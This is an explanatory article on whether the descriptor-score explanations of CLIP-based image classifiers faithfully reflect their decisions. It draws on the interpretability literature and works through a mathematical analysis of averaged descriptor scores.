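# Are the verbal explanations of vision-language classifiers faithful to the model's decision?

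## How a classifier can label images through verbal descriptions

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a list, such as "hen" or "school bus". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of numerical operations that people can't read as reasons. Since 2022, researchers have built classifiers that score the picture against short verbal descriptions of each class ("two legs", "red, brown or white feathers"), pick the class whose descriptions score best on average, and show the user those scores as the reason for the label. It is disputed whether this explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what produced the label.

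These classifiers depend on vision-language models, neural networks that learn from images and text together. The usual choice is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021.

### CLIP and zero-shot classification

A conventional classifier learns from photographs that people have labelled. ImageNet, the best-known collection, has 1,000 classes and 1.28 million labelled training photographs, and a conventional classifier trained on it can output only those 1,000 labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which instead learns from images and the text that accompanies them on the internet. The researchers collected 400 million image-text pairs, using 500,000 search terms to cover a wide range of subjects, and trained CLIP to match each image with its text.

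CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. Image and text embeddings have the same number of entries and lie in the same space, so a program can compare a picture directly with a sentence. It compares them by cosine similarity, which for two vectors a and b equals a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). This is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, so the similarity is just the sum of the products of matching entries. CLIP runs the two encoders separately and combines their outputs only when it computes the similarity.

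In training, CLIP receives a batch of N image–text pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every text, which gives an N × N table. N of the entries belong to real pairs. Training adjusts both encoders to raise those N similarities and lower the other N² − N. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the model had to match each image to its own text among 32,768 candidates, and each text to its own image among as many. *Generative Models* (2026), an overview, describes the objective as a classification task that runs in both directions.

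A model that can match images with texts can also classify images if the user writes a text for each class. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the user puts each class name into a template, "a photo of a {class}", and the text encoder turns each sentence into an embedding. The image encoder then embeds the image, and the class whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding becomes the label. If the user wants probabilities, CLIP multiplies the similarities by a scale factor learned in training and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to one without changing their order. The whole procedure is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled examples from the target dataset. With it, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on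 all 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs.

The wording of the text affects the classifier's accuracy. Radford and colleagues point out that few captions on the internet are a single word, and that a bare class name can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for construction cranes and the birds called cranes, and "boxer" in a dataset of pets means a breed of dog. Using "a photo of a {label}" instead of the bare name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging the embeddings of 80 differently worded templates, such as "a photo of a big {label}" and "a photo of a small ...", added another 3.5 points. The text given to the encoder is called a prompt, so researchers call this averaging prompt ensembling.

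### Classification by description

Zero-shot CLIP gives an image one score per class and assigns the class with the highest score. A user who wants to know why the image was labeled "hen" has only those scores to look at. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, note that a person justifying that label would mention the bird's beak or describe its feathers. Their method, classification by description, compares the image with phrases of this kind. It requires no training because it uses CLIP unchanged and gets the phrases from GPT-3, a large language model.

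The first step is to write the descriptors, the short phrases that name visible features of a class. Writing them by hand for 1,000 classes would be slow, so Menon and Vondrick asked GPT-3 about each class: "What are useful features for distinguishing a {category name} in a photo?" They also started the answer themselves and ended with a hyphen, which was usually enough to make the model continue with a bulleted list. Including one or two sample lists in the prompt made the format more reliable. The seven entries in their sample for "lemur" include "long tail", "large eyes" and "clawed hands and feet". The descriptors for "hen" include the two legs and the red, brown or white feathers mentioned above. A short script strips the hyphens, and each line becomes one descriptor. Menon and Vondrick did not tune the prompt after this first round.

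GPT-3 receives only the class name, not the images. Most of the descriptor lists it produces are sensible. Some descriptors are specific to one class, like the stop sign on a school bus, while others appear in several lists, like "cash register" for both "shoe store" and "barber shop". Menon and Vondrick also report some failures. The list for "jackfruit" includes taste and smell, which photographs can't show. For "Vespa", a make of scooter in ImageNet, GPT-3 described a wasp because the word means "wasp" in Italian.

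The second step puts each descriptor into a sentence with its class name, in the form "{class name}, which has {descriptor}" (or "which is"). In the standard version of the method, CLIP's text encoder therefore receives "lion, which has tawny or golden fur" rather than "tawny or golden fur" alone. Menon and Vondrick kept the class name because descriptors are often relative to the class. A mouse with a "long tail" still has a shorter tail than an elephant with a "short tail", so the phrase alone does not specify what the image should show. Because the class name is included, a descriptor shared by two classes produces two different sentences and usually two different scores.

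The third step turns these sentences into one number per class. Write D(c) for the set of descriptors of class c, |D(c)| for how many there are, and φ(d, x) for the descriptor score, which measures how well descriptor d fits image x. The class score is the mean:

s(c, x) = (1 / |D(c)|) Σ φ(d, x), where the sum runs over all d in D(c).

Menon and Vondrick formally define φ as the log probability that the descriptor pertains to the image, but the working classifier uses CLIP's similarity between the image and the full sentence instead. They chose a sum so that an image can still score well when some features are out of view, and they divide by the number of descriptors because the lists differ in length. The classifier picks the class with the highest s(c, x). A user can compute the text embeddings once and store them, so classifying a new image takes one pass through the image encoder and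 a set of multiplications, much as with ordinary CLIP.

The project page for *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (2023) shows example scores for a picture of food. The scores exceed 1, the maximum for a cosine similarity, so they must be cosine similarities multiplied by some factor, most likely 100.

| Class | Descriptors | Highest descriptor score | Lowest descriptor score | Class score |
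|---|---|---|---|---|
| breakfast burrito | 7 | "eggs", 32.2 | "cheese", 30.7 | 31.4 |
| ceviche | 5 | "served with onions, peppers, and cilantro", 28.7 | "marinated in citrus juice", 27.6 | 28.2 |
| cannoli | 5 | "chocolate chips", 27.6 | "made of fried dough", 24.7 | 25.5 |
| bibimbap | 4 | "can be served with kimchi on the side", 25.2 | "a bowl of rice", 21.6 (tied) | 23.2 |

The seven scores for the burrito are 32.2 (eggs), 31.8 (a flour tortilla), 31.5 (vegetables), 31.4 (salsa), 31.1 (hot sauce), 31.0 (meat) and 30.7 (cheese). Their average is 31.4. No other class in the display comes within three points of that, so the classifier labels the image "breakfast burrito".

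The explanation is a bar chart of these descriptor scores. The predicted label appears under the image, and below it is one bar per descriptor, with its length showing the score. Menon and Vondrick place a second chart beside it, in red, for the class that ordinary CLIP chose by mistake. In one example, CLIP labels an airliner "albatross". The "airliner" chart has high bars for aircraft features, and the "albatross" chart shows the scores of the bird's descriptors on the same image. Menon and Vondrick offer the albatross scores as the reason their classifier did not choose that class.

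### The claim of explainability and the reported results

Menon and Vondrick claim that their method is explainable, but they vary the strength of the claim. In the abstract they write that the method "gains some level of inherent explainability", in the introduction they call it "inherently explainable", and in the method section they call it "explainable by construction". Their argument in each case is that the classifier has to compute the descriptor scores before it can choose a label, so the scores show what the decision was based on. In their example, a person can know that a picture was labeled "tiger" "because the model saw its stripes rather than its tail".

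Menon and Vondrick contrast classification by description with explanations derived from a decision already made. A heatmap, for instance, colours the regions of a picture that most influenced the decision. Other systems train a language model to write a sentence justifying the classifier's output, but the classifier may not have used anything the sentence mentions. In classification by description, they argue, the classifier derives its decision from the explanation.

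Interpretable models are often less accurate, and this one attracted interest partly because its reported accuracy went up. With ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions of CLIP, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 58.46% to 62.97%. Across nine versions of CLIP, the gain was about 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points on ImageNet and similar on ImageNetV2, a second set of test images for the same classes. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, it was only 0.4 to 2.1 points. Menon and Vondrick suspect that GPT-3 did not produce the specialised features that distinguish one bird species from another. The baseline in all these comparisons is CLIP with the bare class name. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) later disputed, in *Waffling around for Performance*, that the content of the descriptors produces the gain.

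In Menon and Vondrick's tests, accuracy depended on the source of the phrases. When they replaced the GPT-3 lists with dictionary definitions from Wiktionary, ViT-B/32 scored 57.91% on ImageNet, below the baseline. Lists from small language models could also lower accuracy, which improved only when the language model was large enough.

Since the descriptors are ordinary text, a user can also add or change classes. CLIP's training ended before the game Wordle became popular and before the container ship Ever Given blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021. Menon and Vondrick added pictures of both to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and searched for them with descriptors from GPT-3, this time choosing ones that did not rely on the class name. All the new pictures appeared in the top ten results. Searching by class name alone found none of the Wordle pictures and 10% of the ship pictures.

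For the class "wedding", GPT-3's list leaned towards Western ceremonies and included a groom in a tuxedo. Menon and Vondrick wrote four more versions of the list, for weddings in Western Africa, China, Japan and Northern India, replacing the tuxedo with, for example, a dashiki or a kimono. They counted a picture as a wedding if any of the five lists had the highest class score. On a test set with ten photographs from each of the four added traditions, the edited classifier was considerably more accurate than CLIP.

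Menon and Vondrick presented the paper at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, whose organisers ranked it in the top 5%. It is still the usual point of comparison, and *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) calls its template and averaging "the standard protocol". Newer methods keep the overall approach but change its components. In *Beyond Heuristic Prompting* (2026), for example, a language model proposes short visual concepts, ideally of six words or fewer, which go into the pattern "A photo of {class} with {concept}".

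### Concept bottleneck models

An older, related family of classifiers also reaches its label through named features, but learns from data how much weight to give each one. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the family in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept bottleneck model has the form f(g(x)), where g scores the image x on k concepts that people have chosen in advance, and f predicts the class from those k scores alone (the "bottleneck"). Koh and colleagues built one such model to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and another to identify the 200 bird species of CUB from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. On the x-rays, the best versions were slightly more accurate than a standard network. On the birds, the best version had an error rate of 19.9%, against 17.5% for the standard network.

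The design lets a user correct individual concept scores. For example, a radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an x-ray artefact for a bone spur can change that score, and f then computes a new grade from the corrected list. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections raised accuracy substantially. They note that a correction changes the concept's value inside the model, not the knee itself.

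The original method needs training images annotated with every concept as well as the class. Later versions do not need the concept annotations. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one well-known "label-free" design, in which a language model writes the list of concepts, CLIP's similarities between images and concepts serve as the training target for the concept scores, and a linear layer learns to predict the class from a small number of those scores. Classification by description also amounts to a linear layer over concept scores, but its weights are fixed at 1/|D(c)| for each descriptor on the class's own list and zero for every other descriptor. A trained linear layer can give a concept any weight, including a negative one, so a high score for a concept may count against a class.

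## What it means for such an explanation to be faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate the faithfulness of an explanation (how accurately it describes what produced the output) from its plausibility (how convincing people find it). They wrote about programs that process language, but the distinction applies equally to images. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "hen" and shows a chart with high bars for "two legs" and "red, brown or white feathers". A person sees two legs and brown feathers in the photograph, and so finds the chart convincing. But the person is relying on the photograph and their knowledge of hens, neither of which contains any information about what the classifier computed.

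### Plausibility, accuracy and usefulness

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness, because people who could already follow the model's computation wouldn't need an explanation of it. Explanations also shouldn't score higher for fitting the correct answer, because a faithful explanation has to account for the model's mistakes too, and may look absurd when it does. In the worst case they describe, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the program reached its prediction.

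People find explanations of wrong answers convincing. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied four methods of explaining image classifiers with nearly 1,000 participants, who found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. In another task, participants saw four predictions for the same image, each with its explanation, and picked the correct one about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the similarity scores some of these classifiers use, so participants might have done better with the full explanation.

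A classifier's accuracy is also a poor guide to faithfulness. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared several networks that sort defects on semiconductor wafers. It deleted the regions that each explanation marked as important and tracked how fast the network's confidence fell. A fast fall gives a low deletion score and suggests a faithful explanation. The most accurate network, with an F1 score (a standard accuracy measure) of 0.853, had the worst deletion score, 0.525, while the least accurate, at 0.747, had the best, 0.211. The networks did not all use the same explanation method, so the deletion scores reflect the method as well as the network. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) found that concept bottleneck models can reach competitive accuracy even with random, meaningless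 "concepts". The accuracy gains that Menon and Vondrick report are therefore not evidence that their explanations are faithful.

Explanations can improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted punctuation unconvincing, so they distrust those answers and make better decisions. But the highlights have nothing to do with how the program reached its answers.

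### Explanation by construction and after the fact

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the best-known case for building the explanation into the model. She calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated for people to understand. The usual way to explain one after the fact ("post hoc") is to fit a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin argues that the imitation can't match the original everywhere, because then it could replace the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

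Even a near-perfect imitation may use different features from the original model. Rudin's example is a program that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she discusses, so an imitation that uses race could make almost the same predictions. It would then give race as the reason for a prediction, although the original program never used race.

Rudin writes that interpretable models "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". One of her examples is a five-line scoring sheet for the risk of rearrest. For instance, it adds one point for two or more prior arrests and subtracts one if the person is at least 40 at release. A reader can check every line against the person's record and add up the points.

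A descriptor chart looks much like this sheet, but it adds up scores that are harder to check than a fact like "two or more prior arrests", which anyone can look up. The score for "stripes" is the output of two neural networks, and a user can't verify it by looking at the animal.

In a direct response to Rudin, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that someone has to verify, with the same tests that apply to explanations made afterwards. They cite attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that set how much it draws on each word, which researchers had treated as built-in explanations until later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) also holds that an inherently interpretable model does not guarantee faithful reasoning, but adds that people can locate the faulty step when the computation is transparent.

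*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) still describes concept-based classifiers as interpretable by design, and it defines an explanation as faithful if it accurately reflects "the true computation process to the final prediction". Whether a descriptor chart meets this definition depends on how much of the process one counts. The chart shows only the last step, an average of a few scores, and leaves out how the image and text encoders produced those scores.

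### Three claims in one argument

Menon and Vondrick argue that their model is interpretable because its descriptors are "both additive and expressed in natural language", so that a user can simply read which ones score high. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The classifier builds its decision from the descriptor scores.
2. The descriptor scores are in plain language.
3. So reading the descriptors with high scores tells us why the classifier chose the label.

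Premise 1 is true of the scores as numbers. Premise 2 is true only of the words printed beside them, since the scores themselves are similarities between vectors. The conclusion is about visible features in the photograph, such as the tiger's stripes. This follows only if each score measures the feature named beside it, and neither premise establishes that. "Explainable by construction" can therefore mean any of three claims, which need different evidence.

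The *sum claim* is that the class score is exactly the mean of the descriptor scores shown to the user. A single chart whose bars did not average to the class score, even allowing for rounding, would refute it. Because the method defines the class score as this mean, such a chart would mean a bug in the program.

The *meaning claim* is that each descriptor score rises and falls with the presence of the feature its words name. To test it, one can compare two images that differ only in that feature. The score should be clearly higher where the feature is present. Two images that share the feature but differ in other ways should score about the same. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, sets a similar condition for decomposability, one sense in which a model can be transparent. Every input, parameter and calculation must have an intuitive explanation, which requires the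 inputs to be "individually interpretable". The descriptor scores are the inputs to the final average, so a simple average of scores that nobody can interpret would not qualify.

The *dependence claim* is that the label depends on the named features in the image. If so, editing those features should shrink the label's lead by roughly as much as the explanation implies, and removing enough of them should change the label. Removing any one feature need not change it, because the class score is an average of the descriptor scores. In the burrito example, "breakfast burrito" has seven descriptors and leads "ceviche" by 3.2 points. If the eggs vanished and only the "eggs" score fell, that score would have to drop by more than 22 points for "breakfast burrito" to lose its lead. The claim fails if the features can be removed without affecting the lead or the label.

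*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds a similar test into its definition of faithfulness. The relevance scores in an explanation must predict the effects of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and the interventions must produce inputs of a kind the model was trained to handle. The second condition matters for images because a grey square pasted over a tiger hides the stripes but also makes the picture unlike those the model learned from, and the square itself might change the label.

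None of the three claims guarantees another. A "stripes" score could track stripes perfectly but vary so little that other scores determine every label. The meaning claim would then hold for that descriptor, but the dependence claim would fail. The label could also depend on stripes through some other score while the score marked "stripes" stayed constant.

The meaning and dependence claims can also be true to a degree. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that researchers usually refute an explanation method with a counterexample, and they expect that one can nearly always be found, because an explanation simplifies what it explains. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given range of inputs. For example, a "stripes" score might track stripes reliably in photographs of animals but not in photographs of shirts.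 The score could still be useful if it failed on one unusual photograph, but a user would want to know how often it fails and on which kinds of images.

### A zebra classifier that responds to grass

An invented example shows how one of the claims can be true while another is false. A classifier has two classes, zebra and horse, and three descriptors for zebra. The zebras in its training photographs nearly always stood in savannah grass, and the score for "black and white stripes" came to respond to the grass rather than the stripes. For simplicity, the horse class scores 27 on every image.

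| Image | "black and white stripes" | "upright mane" | "tufted tail" | Zebra score | Horse score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra on savannah grass | 31 | 27 | 26 | 28 | 27 | zebra |
| Same image, stripes painted out | 31 | 27 | 26 | 28 | 27 | zebra |
| Same zebra in a concrete yard | 25 | 27 | 26 | 26 | 27 | horse |

In each row, the three descriptor scores average to the zebra score, so the sum claim holds. The meaning claim fails because the "stripes" score stays at 31 when the stripes are gone and falls to 25 when they are clearly visible but the ground is concrete. The dependence claim also fails, because the label stays the same without the stripes and changes when the ground changes.

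A user who sees only the first image will notice nothing wrong. The label is correct, the highest bar is for "black and white stripes", and the animal has them. Accuracy will also be high if most of the test photographs of zebras also show grassland.

If the user deletes "black and white stripes" from the list, the zebra score for the first image becomes (27 + 26) / 2 = 26.5, and the label switches to horse. This shows only that the label depends on the score beside those words, because the user has changed the classifier and left the photograph alone. The check could therefore mislead the user into thinking that the stripes themselves mattered. Testing the dependence claim requires changing the stripes in the image.

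### Prototype networks

Something close to the zebra case has happened in real, related classifiers. Menon and Vondrick say their work was partly inspired by ProtoPNet, the prototype network that Chen, Li and colleagues, including Rudin, presented in *This Looks Like That* (2018). ProtoPNet identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with patches from its training images.

ProtoPNet first turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors. It has ten prototypes for each of 200 species, all vectors of the same length as those in the grid. The network finds the grid vector closest to each prototype and converts the distance r between them into a similarity score, log((r² + 1) / (r² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when r is zero. Each species' score is a weighted sum of these similarity scores. During training, Chen and colleagues replace every prototype with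 the vector of the nearest training patch from its species, so that a user can look at the patch. On a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the prototype for that species' head scored 3.954, and the prototype for a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447.

The case for ProtoPNet resembles the case for descriptors. Chen and colleagues stress that the network uses its explanations to classify, and Rudin calls them "the actual computations of the model". *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers, gives the usual reasons for considering ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the final layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two reasons support a weighted version of the sum claim. The third is much closer to the meaning claim and draws most of the criticism.

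Menon and Vondrick acknowledge that in such a network "similarity to the prototypes is estimated with a black box neural network". The user sees which patches counted and by how much, but not why the network rated them similar to the prototypes. Elhadri and colleagues conclude that the similarity score lacks clear semantics. They reproduce an example in which ProtoTree, a related classifier, gives scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs of patches that may not look alike to a person.

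Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, came closest to building the zebra classifier. They applied heavy JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces in an image, to the photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species and trained ProtoPNet on all 200. When they replaced compressed test photographs that the network had classified correctly with the uncompressed originals, the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell, although people can barely tell the two versions apart. The network had been relying partly on the compression traces, while its explanations still showed one bird part next to another. Hoffmann and colleagues urge caution but do not dispute that prototypes are useful in general.

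The background can also affect a prototype's score. ProtoPNet draws a box around the part of the image that matched, and users assume that the score depends on what is inside. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) altered only the pixels outside the box, and in one example the score fell by 75%. They chose the alterations to lower the score as much as possible, so the result doesn't show how often this matters in ordinary photographs. Extra training that penalised the effect reduced it in all four types of network they tested.

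In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced a bird classifier's prototypes with patches from photographs of cars. The classifier still identified species with 85% accuracy, and its explanations now matched parts of birds to parts of cars.

Even when a match looks sensible, the user may misread which features produced it. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) changed an image's hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture, one at a time, and measured how much the similarity score changed. For one prototype, from a spotted catbird, a person would probably look for something green, but hue did not matter and the match came from the dotted texture. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce such misreadings by showing several patches for each prototype,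 so users can see what the patches have in common.

Reading only the highest scores can also leave most of a prediction unexplained. *Tell me why* (2025) reports that most score sheets from prototype networks show just three or four prototypes, which together often account for only a small fraction of the final prediction.

Menon and Vondrick replace the patches with phrases, which they consider easier to read and edit. A phrase such as "black and white stripes" answers the question that Nauta and colleagues raised, because it names the property that is supposed to match. But the score may depend on a different property. A ProtoPNet prototype is the vector of a real patch that the user can inspect, whereas a descriptor has no such patch, so its link to the feature it names depends entirely on what CLIP learned in training.

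## What averaging descriptor scores guarantees

The sum claim is true for every image and has a one-line proof. The proof also shows that the classifier can choose its label without computing any descriptor score, which weakens the argument that the method is explainable by construction.

### One vector per class

Write v for the embedding of image x and t₁, …, tₙ for the embeddings of the n prompts of class c. Since all of these have length 1, each descriptor score is the dot product v·tᵢ, and the class score is

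s(c, x) = (1/n)(v·t₁ + … + v·tₙ) = v·m, where m = (1/n)(t₁ + … + tₙ).

The sum claim follows from the first equality alone, which defines the class score. In the example scores that Menon and Vondrick put online, the class score displayed for "cannoli" is 25.54, the average of its five bars (27.6, 25.4, 25.0, 25.0 and 24.7).

The second equality holds because a dot product distributes over a sum, so averaging the scores gives the same number as averaging the prompt embeddings and taking the dot product of the result with v. The mean vector m doesn't depend on the image, so each class has one fixed vector, and the method picks the class whose vector has the largest dot product with v. This makes it a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) describes ordinary zero-shot CLIP as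 a linear readout whose weights come from the text encoder. Classification by description uses the same kind of classifier with different weights.

The model does not have to score individual descriptors to make a prediction, although Menon and Vondrick argue that it is "required to construct predictions by first estimating descriptor similarities". GPT-3's lists average 5.8 descriptors per class, according to *Descriptor and Word Soups* (Liao, Tsiligkaridis and Kulis, 2023). A programmer could average each class's prompt embeddings once, delete the originals and keep only the mean vectors, of which ImageNet would need 1,000. The program would give every image the same label as before, apart from rounding errors, without computing a score for "stripes".

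The decomposition is still useful because it is exact. The "eggs" prompt contributes 32.2/7, or 4.6 points, to the score of "breakfast burrito". An imitation model of the kind Rudin criticises can only approximate such contributions.

The effect of editing a prompt can also be calculated exactly. If a user replaces prompt tᵢ with a new prompt t′, each image's score for that class changes by v·(t′ − tᵢ)/n, and its scores for all other classes stay the same. The user can therefore work out the effect on a whole collection of images before adopting the change. Retraining a conventional network to fix one class can also change the scores of other classes.

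In the wedding experiment, the edit gave the class five mean vectors, one for each list, instead of just one. The class takes the best of the five scores, which can't be lower than the original list's score, so no photograph that the original list labelled "wedding" could lose the label. But the test set contained only weddings, so we can't tell from it whether the edited classifier labels more christenings or school proms as weddings.

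### Different phrases with the same decisions

A class score can have more than one exact decomposition, because many sets of vectors have the same mean. With two prompts, if u is any vector at right angles to m with length √(1 − ‖m‖²), then m + u and m − u both have length 1, as CLIP embeddings must, and their mean is m. In a space of several hundred dimensions there are infinitely many choices of u. All of them give the same class score for every image, but the two bars are v·m + v·u and v·m − v·u, so their heights depend on u.

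In the invented example below, three lists for "zebra" have the same mean vector. The scores are for one photograph and use the scale of Menon and Vondrick's display.

| List | Scores of its two descriptors | Class score |
|---|---|---|
| A | "striped coat" 33, "tufted tail" 27 | 30 |
| B | "upright mane" 30, "hoofed feet" 30 | 30 |
| C | "long face" 28, "grazing on grass" 32 | 30 |

A user with list A would conclude that the coat mattered most, and a user with list C would conclude that the grazing did. Each chart correctly shows its own classifier's arithmetic. But the three classifiers give the same label to any photograph, so no one could tell from the labels which list was in use.

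Real phrases have only certain embeddings, so two lists will rarely have exactly the same mean, but a close match can be enough to preserve the label. If a new list moves a class's mean vector by a distance δ, no image's score for that class can change by more than δ. The burrito's lead of 3.2 points is 0.032 as a cosine, so any new list that moved its mean by less than 0.032 would not change the label, whatever the new phrases were about.

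The labels also don't depend on anything that all classes have in common. Adding the same vector w to every class's mean shifts every class score by v·w and changes no decision. So part of each bar's height may not affect the choice between classes.

The phrases explain where m came from. GPT-3 wrote "tawny or golden fur", the text encoder embedded it, and that embedding shifted the vector for "lion". But the chart is meant to explain why one particular photograph received its label, and for that purpose the choice of phrases is partly arbitrary.

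### The comparison with prompt ensembling

Menon and Vondrick distinguish their method, which averages the image's similarities to the prompts, from prompt ensembling, which compares the image with the average prompt. In their view, only their method "enables interpretability", because its class score splits into one similarity per descriptor. Later researchers have mostly ignored the distinction. *LLMs as Visual Explainers* (2023) says that averaging descriptor scores "achieves prompt ensembling", and *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues, 2024) also treats it as ensembling.

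Prompt ensembling and Menon and Vondrick's method differ only in normalisation. Ensembling averages a class's prompt embeddings and rescales the mean, m, to length 1, as described in *build zero shot classifier*, a documentation page for the open-source package OpenCLIP. For an image embedding v, its score is v·m/‖m‖, while Menon and Vondrick's is v·m. Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues (2023) also state in *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets* that averaging texts and averaging similarities are equivalent up to normalisation. In the code that Roth (2023) released for *Waffling around for Performance*, a single option switches between the two methods.

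The whole difference is therefore the factor ‖m‖, the length of the mean vector. Its square is

‖m‖² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ tᵢ·tⱼ,

which is the average similarity over all pairs of prompts in the class, counting each prompt's similarity of 1 with itself. If different prompts have an average similarity of r, this equals 1/n + (1 − 1/n)r. The more alike the prompts are, the longer the mean vector.

Menon and Vondrick's class score is ‖m‖ times the cosine between the image and m, the mean of the class's normalized prompt embeddings. The length ‖m‖ grows as the prompts become more alike, and the cosines are normally positive, so a class with near-identical prompts gains an advantage on every image. GPT-3 sometimes produces repetitive prompts by accident. Its list for "hair spray" repeats a descriptor word for word, and the two copies have a similarity of 1.

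Here is an invented example with two classes, A and B. A's prompts resemble one another more than B's do.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity over all pairs of prompts | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Length of the mean vector, ‖m‖ | 0.949 | 0.894 |
| Cosine between the image and m (the ensembling score) | 0.300 | 0.310 |
| Mean descriptor score, v·m | 0.285 | 0.277 |

Ensembling picks B, whose mean vector points closer to the image, while classification by description picks A. The user would see higher bars for A and take them as evidence about the photograph, although A won only because its phrases are so similar to one another.

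The number of prompts has a similar effect, because dividing by n doesn't fully correct for list length. With r = 0.85, the mean vector has length 0.962 for a list of two prompts and 0.930 for a list of ten. On the scale of the online display, an image with a cosine of 0.30 with both means would score 28.9 for the short list and 27.9 for the long one.

In practice the factor hardly affects accuracy. Liao and colleagues scored the same GPT-3 descriptors both ways with ViT-B/16, a mid-sized version of CLIP:

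| Test images | Mean of scores | Normalised mean vector |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| Ten other datasets, average | 65.42% | 65.63% |
| Four altered versions of ImageNet, average | 58.42% | 58.40% |

Neither method is consistently better. They have similar accuracy but could still label some images differently, since each could be right on images the other gets wrong. However, nothing here suggests that leaving out the normalisation turns ensembling into a different kind of classifier.

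Averaging descriptor scores also doesn't make the class score easier to decompose than ensembling does. The ensembling score is a sum too, (1/n) Σᵢ (v·tᵢ)/‖m‖, so dividing each of Menon and Vondrick's bars by ‖m‖, which is constant for the class, gives the bars for ensembling. A program could chart CLIP's 80 handwritten templates the same way, with one bar for "a photo of a big hen" and another for "a photo of a small hen". Those bars would average exactly to the class score, but hardly anyone would accept them as reasons for the label. Menon and Vondrick's chart differs because its phrases name features of hens, so its value as an explanation depends on the meaning claim, and the arithmetic provides no evidence for that claim.

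### Log probabilities and similarities

The meaning of the summed scores depends on whether φ is a log probability, as in Menon and Vondrick's formal definition, or the CLIP similarity that their classifier actually uses.

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the features were independent, the sum would be the log probability that all of them are present. Dividing the sum by n gives the logarithm of the probabilities' geometric mean, which a single probability near zero sharply lowers. Suppose one class has descriptors with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, and another has 0.3 for all three. The geometric means are 0.09 and 0.3, so the second class scores higher, even though two of the first class's features are very likely present.

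Menon and Vondrick wanted the opposite, for a class to score well even when some of its features are out of view. Similarities do behave that way. The burrito's highest and lowest descriptor scores are only 1.5 points apart, so dropping one score from the highest value to the lowest would lower the class score by only 0.2 points. The classifier they built therefore suits their stated aim better than the one they defined. But a similarity of 0.31 for "salsa" does not mean there is a 31% chance that the picture contains salsa, and no particular value marks a feature as absent.

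Softmax partly links the two readings. Applying it to the prompts of all classes together gives prompt i the probability pᵢ = exp(k v·tᵢ)/Z, where k is CLIP's scale factor and Z is the sum of these exponentials over all the prompts. Then log pᵢ = k v·tᵢ − log Z, and its average over the prompts of class c is k s(c, x) − log Z. Since Z is the same for every class, ranking the classes by this average gives the same order as classification by description.

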